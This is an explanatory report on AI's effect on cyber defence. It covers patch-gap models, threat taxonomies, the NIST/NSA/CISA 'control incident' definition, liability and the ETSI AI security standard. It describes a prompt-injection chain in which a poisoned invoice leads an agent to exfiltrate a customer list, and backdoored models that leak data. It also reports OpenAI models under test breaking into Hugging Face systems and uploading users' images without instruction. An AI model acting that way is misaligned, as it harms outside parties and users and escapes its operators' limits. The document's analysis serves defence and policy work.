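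There is strong evidence that defenders patch slowly, and most of it has little to do with AI. The telecoms company Verizon's annual study of breaches, covered in Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. That median presumably excludes flaws still open, since organisations had fixed far fewer than half, so the real delay is longer. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports that the credit-rating company Moody's found a median of 87 days for exploited flaws and 107 days for others.

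Finding flaws faster may worsen the repair backlog before it improves it, because somebody has to check every new finding. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes reports of flaws increasing while the capacity to repair them stagnates. It says the resulting backlog forced programmes for reporting flaws to close, including the one for cURL, a widely used piece of software.

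The best reply is that defenders don't have to fix everything quickly. In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to rank flaws by risk, based on whether the affected system faces the internet, whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they can fully automate the exploit, and whether it gives them control of the system. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. But Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expects frequent three-day deadlines and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

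An attacker needs only one way in to start an attack. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an international expert review, points out that attackers usually need several further steps, and defenders can detect them at each one. If an attack takes eight steps and defenders have an independent 20% chance of catching each, the attacker gets through unnoticed only 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of the time. But detection helps only if someone responds before the attack is over. A team that reads its alerts the next morning would often be too late to stop agents as fast as those in the ConnectWise attack.

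*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested the balance more directly, in contests where AI agents attacked their opponents' systems while defending identical ones. It found no significant advantage for either side when defenders had to patch without breaking the service. Real organisations, such as hospitals and banks, rarely face attackers on such equal terms, so the result is better evidence about the agents than about those organisations.

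### The exposure window

A simple model combines the speed of exploitation with the speed of patching. Count both from the day a flaw becomes public:

exposure = time to patch − time to exploit

In a hypothetical example, an organisation that patches after 30 days is exposed for 25 days if attackers have an exploit after 5. If AI cuts these times to 10 days and 1 day, exposure falls to 9 days, even though attackers have sped up by a larger factor. But an organisation that still takes 30 days to patch is now exposed for 29 days.

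Risk also depends on the number of attempts per day, which rises as attacks become easier to mount. Going from 25 days to 9 cuts exposure by a factor of about 2.8. If attackers try more than about 2.8 times as often, even the faster organisation faces more attempts while exposed than it did before.

Measured figures produce a surprisingly wide range of answers:

| | Exploit after 80 days (VulnCheck, median) | Exploit after −7 days (Mandiant, mean) |
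|---|---|---|
| Patch after 43 days (Verizon, median) | −37 days | 50 days |
| Patch after 87 days (Moody's, median) | 7 days | 94 days |

A result of −37 days would mean that the typical defender finishes patching more than a month before attacks begin, and 94 days would mean that attackers have about three months to exploit a flaw before the typical defender patches it. But the figures come from different flaws, organisations and periods, and they aren't all measured from the same starting point. Subtracting one median from another also doesn't give the median exposure. The choice of sources can therefore determine whether a single figure for the "patch gap" favours attackers or defenders.

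### What defenders have on their side

Defenders can give an AI system their source code, configuration files and network plans, while an outside attacker often has to work some of these out. This advantage is smaller for open-source software, because attackers can read the source code too.

Defenders can also get the strongest models earlier. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, for example, and OpenAI has followed a similar policy. In June 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber only to vetted security companies and researchers (Axios, *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*, 2026). It extended access through security vendors in August (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). In November it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, initially for a small number of approved customers (Shao, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, 2026).

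Automated repair is potentially defenders' most important advantage. In a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes an internal campaign in which its agents wrote all the patches. The company had to roll back only 0.53% of the fixes. But its staff found that some patches programmers had accepted were not running on its machines, and a patch does not help until someone installs it. The campaign also took more than 250 people, and OpenAI does not report the average time from finding a flaw to fixing it.

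Repair matters so much because it affects whether defenders benefit when both sides invest more. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) argue that such investment can help attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find a share p of them. If defenders fix everything they find, attackers are left with 100 × p × (1 − p) usable flaws. If defenders fix only half of what they find, attackers are left with 100 × p × (1 − p/2).

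| Share each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if they fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |

Better discovery eventually favours the defender if repair is complete, but steadily worsens the defender's position if half of the repairs are missing. Real software is more complicated, since programmers keep adding flaws and both sides tend to find the easy ones first. But Verizon's 26% is a good reason to doubt that most organisations are in the middle column. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* similarly points out that theories of this kind assume companies will invest in defence.

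### The "defender's window" and the August letter

OpenAI calls the present period a *defender's window*, which its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) defines as a limited opportunity to put advanced AI into defenders' hands before advanced offensive capabilities become widely available. The idea appeared earlier in *The Defender's Window*, an essay by OpenAI's president, Brockman, which put open-weight models only a few months behind the frontier in hacking ability.

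According to Poireault, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to seven months (roughly 120 to 210 days), down from six to ten months. An organisation that gets a new model on the first day and needs 87 days to patch can finish in time. One that gets the model three months later may have as little as a month left. The gap also gives no protection against attackers who use frontier models through stolen keys or fraudulent accounts.

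Each new frontier model gives defenders another head start, so "window" is a slightly misleading word. The advantage would disappear only if open-weight models caught up completely or developers released new models to everyone at once. Defenders do, however, have limited time to fix the flaws that any one generation of models can find.

*Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) reports that on August 27, 2026, more than 100 companies signed an open letter based on the same idea. They included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the payment companies Visa and Mastercard, and many security vendors. The letter, which OpenAI titled *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, asks every organisation to treat cyber defence as an immediate leadership priority. It asks security companies to share intelligence and help install their tools, governments to fund essential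 services that lack staff or money, and AI companies to provide model access, funding and training. It contains no deadlines, sums of money or penalties.

Many signatories sell what the letter recommends. AI companies earn money when defenders use more AI, and security vendors earn money when customers buy more tools. Brockman's essay is fairly open about this, noting that OpenAI has plenty of competitors, but several of its ten recommended steps involve OpenAI products. The warning may still be right, and the Five Eyes intelligence partners, which have no models to sell, also say that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation. But the companies' financial interest is a good reason to look for evidence from outside the industry before accepting that buying more AI is the remedy.

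### Who gains least

TechInformed notes that hospitals, school districts and water utilities often can't run frontier cyber models themselves. OpenAI plans to reach them through security providers that manage systems for many customers. This is sensible, but a break-in at one provider can expose all its customers, as the ConnectWise attack showed.

Small firms have had some protection because they were hardly worth an attacker's time. Moody's analysts expect AI to weaken that protection by making attacks cheaper. Firms that rent most of their software as a cloud service are better placed, because the provider can patch it for all its customers at once.

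Old industrial equipment may never get a patch, because its maker no longer supports it or installing the patch would mean shutting down a plant. In the exposure model, the time to patch is then infinite, so writing patches faster doesn't reduce exposure. The August letter recommends "compensating controls" for such systems. For example, an operator can put an old pump controller on a separate network and block remote logins.

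Poorer countries probably gain little from restricted early access, though there is less evidence for this. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to state and local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. That list seems to fit American institutions better than, for example, a health ministry in a low-income country. Such a ministry may still benefit from safer open-source software if it has staff to install the updates.

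### Measurements that would decide the question

It would be most useful for researchers to track the same flaws across the same organisations, recording when a working exploit for each flaw first existed and when each organisation had the fix running. They would then compare the results by sector and size. If exposure fell for small hospitals as well as for large technology companies, the case that AI favours defenders would be much stronger.

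Researchers would also need to count successful breaches and losses in a fixed group of organisations that report all of them. Counting attacks isn't enough. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that an apparent increase in attacks may come from better detection.

One way to test restricted access is to measure what share of zero-days defenders' models had already found when attackers first used them. A high share would mean early access works and slow repair is the main problem. A low share would mean the two sides are finding different flaws, so a head start of a few months adds less safety than OpenAI suggests.

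Finally, laboratories could give attacking and defending agents the same model and budget on a realistic network, require the defenders to keep the network running, and then increase both budgets together. If break-ins became rarer as the budgets grew, more AI on both sides would favour defence, at least for organisations that can afford to match attackers' spending.

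## How official taxonomies sort the threats

Counting AI-related break-ins requires agreement on which events to count. The official taxonomies differ on this, mainly because they divide the subject by different principles. Some sort by the role AI plays in an event, others by the attacker's steps, the weakness in the system, the cause of the harm, or the stage at which it arises. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026), in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile"*, list the need for a consistent AI taxonomy among the main themes in discussions of NIST's profile.

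### The role of AI

The draft profile by Megas and colleagues is organized around the work of a security team. Its headings are "Secure" (AI as target), "Thwart" (AI as the attacker's tool) and "Defend". They are practical because a manager can assign each to a different person. But they sort tasks rather than events, so the same attack can fall under "Secure" at one company and "Thwart" at another.

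ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, used nearly the same categories in 2020: the security of AI, the use of AI in defence, and the malicious use of AI.

Speakers at a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 divided the threats differently. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) listed three roles for AI: victim, deceiver and "force-multiplier". As a deceiver, AI can write phishing emails for an attacker or run a decoy system for a defender to lure intruders away. As a force-multiplier, it can run an attack campaign or help detect one. Nelson noted that the working definition NIST shares with CISA covers AI as a victim but not as a deceiver. NIST's general guide to incident response also doesn't assume that defenders use AI, which leaves open what it should advise when only the attacker does.

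*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) divides incidents into two classes. AI is the object when somebody attacks it, for instance by poisoning its data, and the subject when its use or malfunction causes harm. The subject class is so broad that no single team would know how to respond to everything in it. It includes a state's hacking campaign, help with a bioweapon, and a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions. The boundary between the classes is also odd in places. Stealing a model counts as an attack on AI, but distilling one to train an uncensored copy counts as misuse, although both leave an outsider with a model that its developer can't control.

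NIST planned to update its advice on cybersecurity incidents to address attacks on AI, and to write new recommendations for misuse and malfunction, with a focus on national security and public safety.

### Attackers' steps and systems' weaknesses

Cheah (2026), in *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them*, describes STRIDE, a threat classification scheme from 1999 that Microsoft made popular. Its six letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Cheah argues that STRIDE assumes software behaves the same way every time, which language models do not, and that newer schemes should cover what it misses.

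The best known of these is ATLAS, from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. It describes attacks from the attacker's point of view, where a *tactic* is what the attacker wants to achieve at some stage and a *technique* is a way of achieving it. The poisoned invoice described earlier would appear as a series of steps: the attacker learns that the company uses an AI agent (reconnaissance), gets the invoice into its mail (initial access), the model follows the planted text (execution), and it emails out the customer list (exfiltration). A defender can then ask at which steps anyone would have noticed the attack. ATLAS also includes case studies, so readers can check whether anyone has used a technique outside a laboratory.

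ATLAS assumes an attacker. If an AI agent breaks into a server on its own initiative, each of its actions may match a listed technique, but there is no adversary to assign them to.

OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, sorts threats by weakness, in lists meant for people who build systems. The 2025 list for language models has ten entries, including prompt injection, poisoning, supply-chain flaws and "excessive agency" (giving a model more tools or permissions than its task needs). It also includes misinformation, which needn't breach confidentiality, integrity or availability. A separate list for agents, published in December 2025, includes goal hijacking, misuse of tools, poisoned memory and "rogue agents" that depart from their intended function.

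OWASP limits its list of risks for language models to ten, so adding a new risk means merging or dropping another. The first list had a separate entry for model theft. The 2025 edition covers copying a model through queries under "unbounded consumption" and largely omits theft of the weights file, so a developer who used it as a complete checklist would miss that threat.

ISO/IEC 27090, an international guidance document on security threats to AI systems, covers mostly the same threats as NIST's attack classes, including poisoning, evasion and model extraction. In 2025 it was a draft international standard, which national bodies vote on and can still ask to change, so citations should name the version. It covers only attacks on AI systems, so it doesn't address the use of AI in attacks, such as AI-written phishing.

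Cheah points out that a taxonomy covers only one of the four usual questions in planning a defence, namely what can go wrong. The others are what the organisation is building, what it will do about the threats, and whether it did a good enough job.

### Cause and intent

ENISA's detailed 2020 scheme sorts threats by the kind of event behind them. Its eight classes are deliberate abuse, interception, physical attack, accidental damage, malfunction, outage, disaster and legal trouble. It therefore covers events such as a flooded data centre, which ATLAS and OWASP leave out. But it predates the spread of AI agents and has no separate category for prompt injection.

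In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit that invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies, divides threats into two classes, intentional and unintentional. Intentional threats include backdoors and model extraction, while unintentional ones include user errors and "unauthorized decisions" by an AI system. The scheme is simple, but it depends on whose intention counts. A model with a planted backdoor does what the attacker intended, though its owner may think for months that it is malfunctioning.

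At the May workshop, McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, distinguished between accidents, security incidents and misuse. He observed that misuse becomes a security incident once there are guardrails. If a company's hosted model answers a request it is supposed to refuse, somebody has defeated a safeguard. The same exchange with an open-weight model that has no safeguards can be classed as misuse instead, because the classification depends on what the developer promised to prevent.

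The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes cyberattacks, malfunctions include loss of control, and systemic risks include effects on jobs and on people's autonomy. This scheme suits a report meant to inform governments about the risks of AI as a whole. It is less useful to a security team because it has no separate category for attacks on AI systems.

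A taxonomy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used in another talk at NIST's workshop, puts AI-enabled cyberattacks under malicious actors, the vulnerabilities of AI systems under privacy and security, and misalignment under system failures. *Misalignment* means that a model pursues goals, or uses means, that its developers didn't intend. These three threats roughly match the earlier sections' division of AI into tool, target and source, though they are in separate classes of a taxonomy that also covers inequality and environmental harm.

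### China's framework

The Chinese standards committee TC260 sorts risks by where they arise. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the framework's first version, from 2024, divided them into *inherent* risks, which come from the technology itself, such as flawed algorithms or insecure data, and *application* risks, which come from its use. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, added *derivative* risks, the wider effects on society and the environment. Under this scheme, poisoned training data is an inherent risk, AI-written phishing is an application risk, and mass unemployment is a derivative risk.

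The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which helps explain why one document covers all of these. An English-speaking committee would probably have split the work between two groups of experts. The advantage of the Chinese approach is that an agent's mistakes and an attack on that agent appear in the same framework. The drawback is that a class such as "application risks" includes problems that have little in common beyond the use of AI.

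Version 2.0 also introduced principles for grading risks by the setting in which an organisation uses AI, the system's capability, and how widely it is used. Most of the Western schemes leave this grading to the reader. ATLAS, for example, puts a poisoned film recommender and a poisoned power station controller in the same class, although they warrant different levels of spending on protection. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* translates the regulator's statement on version 2.0, which presents the framework partly as an offer of cooperation across borders and industries.

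TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) replaced version 2.0 in September 2026 and kept the same three classes. Application risks now take up more pages than the other two classes together, and a separate appendix covers agents. In the preface, TC260 writes that AI has made cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale, and that risks are spreading from networks to the physical world. It also calls for vigilance about AI that improves itself, in case the technology develops faster than people can foresee or control. An official quoted in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), on China's national radio website 央广网, said there is still no regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components, or the strength of guardrails.

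### What counts as a control incident

The October 2026 guide by NIST, NSA and CISA gives the most precise official definition of harm that starts with the AI. In a *control incident*, one or more agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise a policy, control or security measure the operator set to define the task or ensure human oversight. The policy can be explicit or implicit, so an agent can cause a control incident by breaking an unwritten rule. The incident may happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it doesn't have to affect anyone outside the organisation. If it almost happened, it is a *near-miss*.

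The agencies define a cybersecurity incident by its target and a control incident by its source, which is why one event can be both.

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. Actions caused by prompt injection or a planted backdoor therefore count as instructed, even if the operator had forbidden them.

It is sensible to separate prompt injections from control incidents because they need different investigations. After a prompt injection, the operator has to find the planted text and whoever wrote it, whereas a control incident has no intruder, so the operator has to ask why the model behaved as it did. According to *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026), the guide is aimed especially at unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards, which outsiders can't examine.

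The wording still leaves some difficult cases. Suppose a well-meaning employee, who is neither the operator nor an adversary, asks an agent to do something outside its limits. Under a literal reading of the definition, the agent's action is uninstructed, even though a person asked for it. Or suppose an attacker plants text that requests only a customer list, and the agent breaks into a second company to get it. The attacker gave an instruction, but not to break in. The agencies say that injected instructions are not the "primary cause" of a control incident, which doesn't fully settle how to classify such cases.

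An operator may also set a goal without mentioning the means. A developer who tells an agent to solve a hard test has not directed it to hack anyone, so a break-in along the way would be uninstructed. That seems right, but it means the vaguer the instructions, the more of an agent's conduct can count as uninstructed. The word "significant" is also open to interpretation. The guide advises organisations to set their own severity scores and lists a shared scoring method as an area for future work.

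### Four cases

Three cases show how much the schemes differ. In the first, a company's AI agent reads a web page with planted instructions and attacks another firm's server. In the second, a thief copies a model's weights and uses the model to commit fraud. In the third, a downloaded model with a backdoor leaks its new owner's customer data when a trigger appears.

The remaining case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test broke into systems at the model library Hugging Face and gained access to internal data and credentials. Nobody had told the models to do this, and *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

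The bodies behind the schemes have not ruled on these cases, so the table gives the most natural reading of each scheme.

| Scheme | Hijacked agent attacks a third party | Stolen model used for crime | Backdoored model leaks data | OpenAI models enter Hugging Face systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber AI Profile | Secure for the agent's owner, Thwart for the third party | Secure for the theft, Thwart if the crime is a cyberattack | Secure | Thwart for Hugging Face, no heading for OpenAI |
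| MITRE ATLAS | Prompt injection, then harm to outsiders | Exfiltration; the later crime is mostly out of scope | Supply-chain compromise, then exfiltration | Techniques may match, but there is no adversary |
| OWASP lists | Prompt injection, agent goal hijack | No clear entry | Supply chain, poisoning | Excessive agency, rogue agents |
| ENISA (2020) | Deliberate abuse | Interception or abuse | Deliberate abuse | Malfunction |
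| ISO/IEC 27090 (draft) | Attack on the agent; the third party is out of scope | Model theft; the crime is out of scope | Poisoning | Out of scope |
| China's Framework 2.0 | Inherent flaw, then application risk | Application risk | Inherent risk | Inherent or application risk |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Malicious use | Malicious use | No clear class | Malfunction |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guide | Cybersecurity incident; instructed | Cybersecurity incident (the theft) | Cybersecurity incident; instructed | Control incident at OpenAI, cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face |

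A company whose AI agent is hijacked to attack a third party is a victim, but it looks like the attacker to the third party because the traffic comes from its network. Only the Cyber AI Profile's division of tasks gives both companies guidance they can use, which it does by classifying the attack under two separate tasks.

Most taxonomies cover the theft of a model but not what the thief later does with it. This is understandable, because a fraud looks the same to its victim whether the criminal stole the model, rented it or downloaded it legally. For the same reason, statistics on AI-enabled crime will rarely show how much of it depends on stolen weights.

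Incidents involving backdoored models are the easiest to misclassify. An owner who sees an AI system sending out data that nobody asked it to send would reasonably record a control incident. If someone later finds the trigger, the same event becomes a cybersecurity incident. Because backdoors are hard to find, some of these incidents will stay misclassified permanently.

The International AI Safety Report applies only loosely to the Hugging Face case. Its discussion of loss of control mainly concerns AI that people cannot bring back under control, whereas OpenAI regained control of its models.

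Descriptions of the Hugging Face case also changed as people learned more. On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an unknown attacker who used an autonomous agent framework. The company thought the model might be a jailbroken commercial one or an unrestricted open-weight one, and it reported the break-in to law enforcement. Four days later, an entry in the OECD's AI incidents monitor, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), classed the event as harm to property caused by an AI agent. The entry was generated automatically and does not represent the OECD's official view. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the event mainly as a security issue, and later as the result of models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

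Hugging Face's first account was reasonable given the evidence it had. From inside the victim's network, an agent acting on its own looks much like one sent by a criminal. Whether an incident counts as a control incident depends on the instructions the agent received, and the operator holds those records. A victim can tell that it has had a cybersecurity incident, but it usually needs the operator's help to find out whether there was also a control incident.

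### Who has to report, and who is liable

None of these taxonomies requires anyone to report anything. The guide by NIST, NSA and CISA includes notifying the government among its ten practices, but all ten are voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, distinguished information sharing from incident reporting in a presentation for NIST, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Information sharing is a continuous exchange among companies, researchers and governments, while incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority about a qualifying event. An event's class matters for reporting mainly when a law uses that class to decide what qualifies, and laws tend to have their own definitions.

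The US definition of a cybersecurity incident doesn't depend on who or what caused it. If an AI agent reads a company's files without lawful authority, the company has had an incident, whether the agent belonged to a spy service or escaped from a test. The category of threat matters more for the developer. If its agent breaks its limits inside a closed test and harms nobody outside, the developer may have had a control incident that no cybersecurity reporting rule was written to cover.

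Existing incident forms record methods better than causes. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that CISA has added detail to its incident form from ATT&CK, the older MITRE scheme on which ATLAS is based. The rule that would make reporting mandatory was still waiting for White House review in November. ATT&CK describes what an intruder does, so it would describe an AI agent that had been hijacked and one that acted without instructions in the same way.

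*Position* (2024) proposes a taxonomy of AI security incidents in which reports would cover a system's intended purpose, supply chain and existing security measures. Supply-chain details would be especially valuable when a model contains a backdoor, because other organisations may have installed the same model. The extra detail would make the form longer, and a company in the middle of an emergency may not want to fill it in.

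A taxonomy doesn't settle liability either, though the facts that determine how an incident is classified can matter a great deal. The main US law against computer intrusion generally requires that a person accessed a system knowingly or intentionally, which is hard to show if nobody ordered the intrusion. A negligence claim doesn't require such intent, but the victim has to show that the operator failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. A court may consider published good practice when it decides what was reasonable, so even a voluntary guide could become evidence.

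Bernard Montel, a technology chief at the security company Tenable, argues in *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* (Collins, 2026) that AI companies use the popular term "rogue" for such events to shift responsibility away from themselves. His objection is fair, although Tenable sells security products. The word suggests an employee who has betrayed a careful employer, but an AI agent cannot take on legal responsibility.

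"Uninstructed" could similarly mislead people if they took it to mean "unforeseeable". The agencies clearly consider uninstructed behavior foreseeable, because they tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit vulnerabilities frequently.

The US has not settled how to divide responsibility among a model's developer, the company that deploys it and its users. NIST listed the question among its areas for future work in November 2026, after the May workshop, which drew more than 400 participants. China's Framework 3.0 is more direct, at least on paper. According to 央广网, it gives companies the main responsibility, and they should build safety into every stage from design to retirement. Companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would make spot checks.

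### The victims' position

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the October guide for leaving victims dangerously exposed. This is slightly overstated for the guide as a whole, since its eighth practice is to coordinate with affected parties, and it advises operators to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents. But the guide is written for organisations that train, test or deploy agents. A hospital that finds somebody else's agent in its network will learn from it what a responsible operator should do, but very little about what to do itself if the operator is unknown or doesn't answer.

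SANS, a security training organisation, asks organisations whether their response plans cover a breach caused by a supplier's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they owe their own customers. Most of the taxonomies don't help with this, because they classify what happened to the AI or what the AI did. A victim first needs to know whether the agent is still active, what it copied and who has the logs.

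After the Hugging Face case, OpenAI searched its records for other incidents. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that the company has been notifying dozens of third parties, starting with cases in which its models may have bypassed security controls, made a service less available or otherwise harmed a website. Some of them presumably did not know that an AI agent had been on their sites. The review also found what OpenAI calls "agent spam", material that agents post on other people's sites and that the owners may have to clean up. Agent spam can be a control incident even when the agent breaches no security control.

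Some of the people affected were OpenAI's own users. By September 25, the company had found 53 instances in which agents had uploaded users' images to image-hosting sites, at unlisted links. In the October guide's terms, an agent was the source and the users' information was the target. The users had never dealt with the hosting sites and could not have discovered what had happened to their images without OpenAI's records.

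## Voluntary standards for securing AI systems

A taxonomy names threats. For an organisation's defences to be checked, a standard must also specify a measure against each threat, who is responsible for it, and what evidence would show whether it is in place. For example, an attacker might replace a shared model file with a doctored copy. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), European Standard EN 304 223, requires developers to release cryptographic hashes of the model components they share. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes if the file does. An assessor can download the component, compute its hash and compare it with the published one.

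Most requirements are harder to check. The same standard requires "proportionate protections" where model weights could be confidential, and the assessor has to decide what is proportionate. The wording doesn't specify whether a developer must keep out a dishonest employee or a foreign intelligence service, whereas RAND's five security levels distinguish between such threats. Passing a check can also provide less assurance than it appears to. A matching hash shows that the file is the one the developer released, but the hash would also match if the developer had unknowingly trained a backdoor into the model.

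### From joint guidelines to a European Standard

EN 304 223 grew out of the *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK's NCSC and the US agency CISA published in November 2023. Agencies from 18 countries, including all the G7 members, Singapore, Nigeria and Chile, endorsed the guidelines. They cover the design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance of AI systems. They are mainly for companies that provide AI systems, whether they train their own model or build on someone else's. Under the guidelines, providers should take responsibility for their customers' security instead of leaving customers to find the safe settings themselves. But the guidelines have no numbered requirements, so companies can't claim to conform to them or be assessed against them.

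The UK government turned this advice into a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. The draft had 12 principles, and after a public consultation the government added a thirteenth, on disposing of old data and models. It intended the code to become an international standard, and ETSI published a version as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025.

A technical specification needs approval only within ETSI, while a European Standard also goes to the national standards bodies for a vote. According to ETSI, that procedure ran from September 8 to December 8, 2025. The national bodies then had until September 30, 2026 to adopt the text and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The process from guidelines to European Standard took 25 months.

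### What EN 304 223 requires

The standard is 16 pages long and covers AI models and systems, including generative AI. It isn't designed for academics who build systems purely for research and won't deploy them. ETSI groups the standard's 13 principles into five phases of a system's life and divides them into 72 numbered provisions. Of these, 49 contain at least one requirement ("shall"), and the other 23 contain only recommendations ("should").

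| Phase | Principles | Provisions with "shall" | Provisions with only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as performance; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility | 18 | 8 |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate | 22 | 9 |
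| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches; 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | 3 | 5 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | 2 | 0 |

Most provisions specify who has to act. *Developers* create or adapt a model or system, *system operators* run it, and *data custodians* control the data it uses. One organisation can have several roles. For example, a hospital that adapts a model to its own patient records and runs it on its wards has all three. The remaining roles, *end-users* and *affected entities*, mostly receive information and support. The definition of affected entities literally covers people "not directly affected" by AI systems, which looks like a drafting error. It presumably means people who are affected without using the system.

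Assigning roles is one of the standard's better features, because a model's maker and its buyer can easily each leave AI security to the other. If a developer can't resolve a threat, it has to tell the operator, and the operator has to tell the users. Developers also have to notify operators of security updates, which operators have to pass on.

The choice between "shall" and "should" matters most after release. Operators must log what the system and its users do, but analysing the logs is only recommended, so a company could conform without ever reading them. Developers must test a model's security before releasing it, but using independent testers is only recommended. Operators may also consider cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance" when they choose controls, so a company that tolerates more risk can do less and still conform.

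In the standard, ETSI calls for record-keeping for some threats because prevention is unrealistic. It accepts that developers will probably discover poisoned public data only after training, "if at all". Developers must document where public training data came from, and should record each page's address and the date they collected it. If someone later reports a poisoned page, the developer can use these records to find out much faster whether the model was trained on it.

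### The US approach: ranking outcomes

NIST has taken a different approach and adapts general security frameworks to AI. The Cyber AI Profile by Megas and colleagues goes through all 106 outcomes of the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, which fall under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Each outcome gets a separate priority for securing AI systems, defending with AI and thwarting AI-enabled attacks. A 1 means high priority, a 2 moderate and a 3 "foundational", which means important but usually less urgent. These are some of the proposed priorities:

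| Outcome | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff have general security training (PR.AT-01) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Systems keep logs for monitoring (PR.PS-04) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Access permissions are limited (PR.AA-05) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Software is maintained and replaced (PR.PS-02) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Backups exist and work (PR.DS-11) | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The separate columns are useful for items such as software maintenance, which is foundational for a company securing its own AI system but urgent for one concerned about attackers who use AI to look for neglected code. The ranking of backups is more debatable, since a victim of AI-assisted ransomware will badly need them. Megas and colleagues call the ranking "a subjective exercise" based on field observations and expert judgement, and expect organisations to adjust it.

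Beside the priorities, the draft Profile has notes on how AI changes each outcome. Often AI changes nothing, and the note is only that standard cybersecurity practices apply. The draft doesn't define AI, so that it can cover everything from search engines to agents. A security manager can use the Profile to decide what to do first, but it has no pass-or-fail requirements, so a customer who wants proof from a supplier will need another document.

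The draft drew more than 1,400 comments, many asking for more on AI agents, according to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026). NIST considered adding a separate section on agents or agent examples under every outcome, but preferred to add material only to selected outcomes because this would keep the document's structure and avoid favouring one type of AI. That is sensible for a framework meant to last, but a company securing one agent will have to collect the relevant advice from many pages.

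Many commenters also asked for more on *zero trust*, the principle that a network should trust no user, device or program by default and check each request. NIST again preferred to include this in selected outcomes. Under zero trust, an agent could get permission to open one folder for ten minutes instead of a permanent password to the whole file server.

The next version of the Profile is late. ClearanceJobs reported that an initial public draft would appear early in 2026, but on April 28 participants in a NIST session were still discussing changes to the Profile's elements and contents (NIST, 2026). In August, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) still presented feedback from January as material for the next draft. One theme of that feedback was the Profile's stability over time.

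### Control overlays and the risk framework

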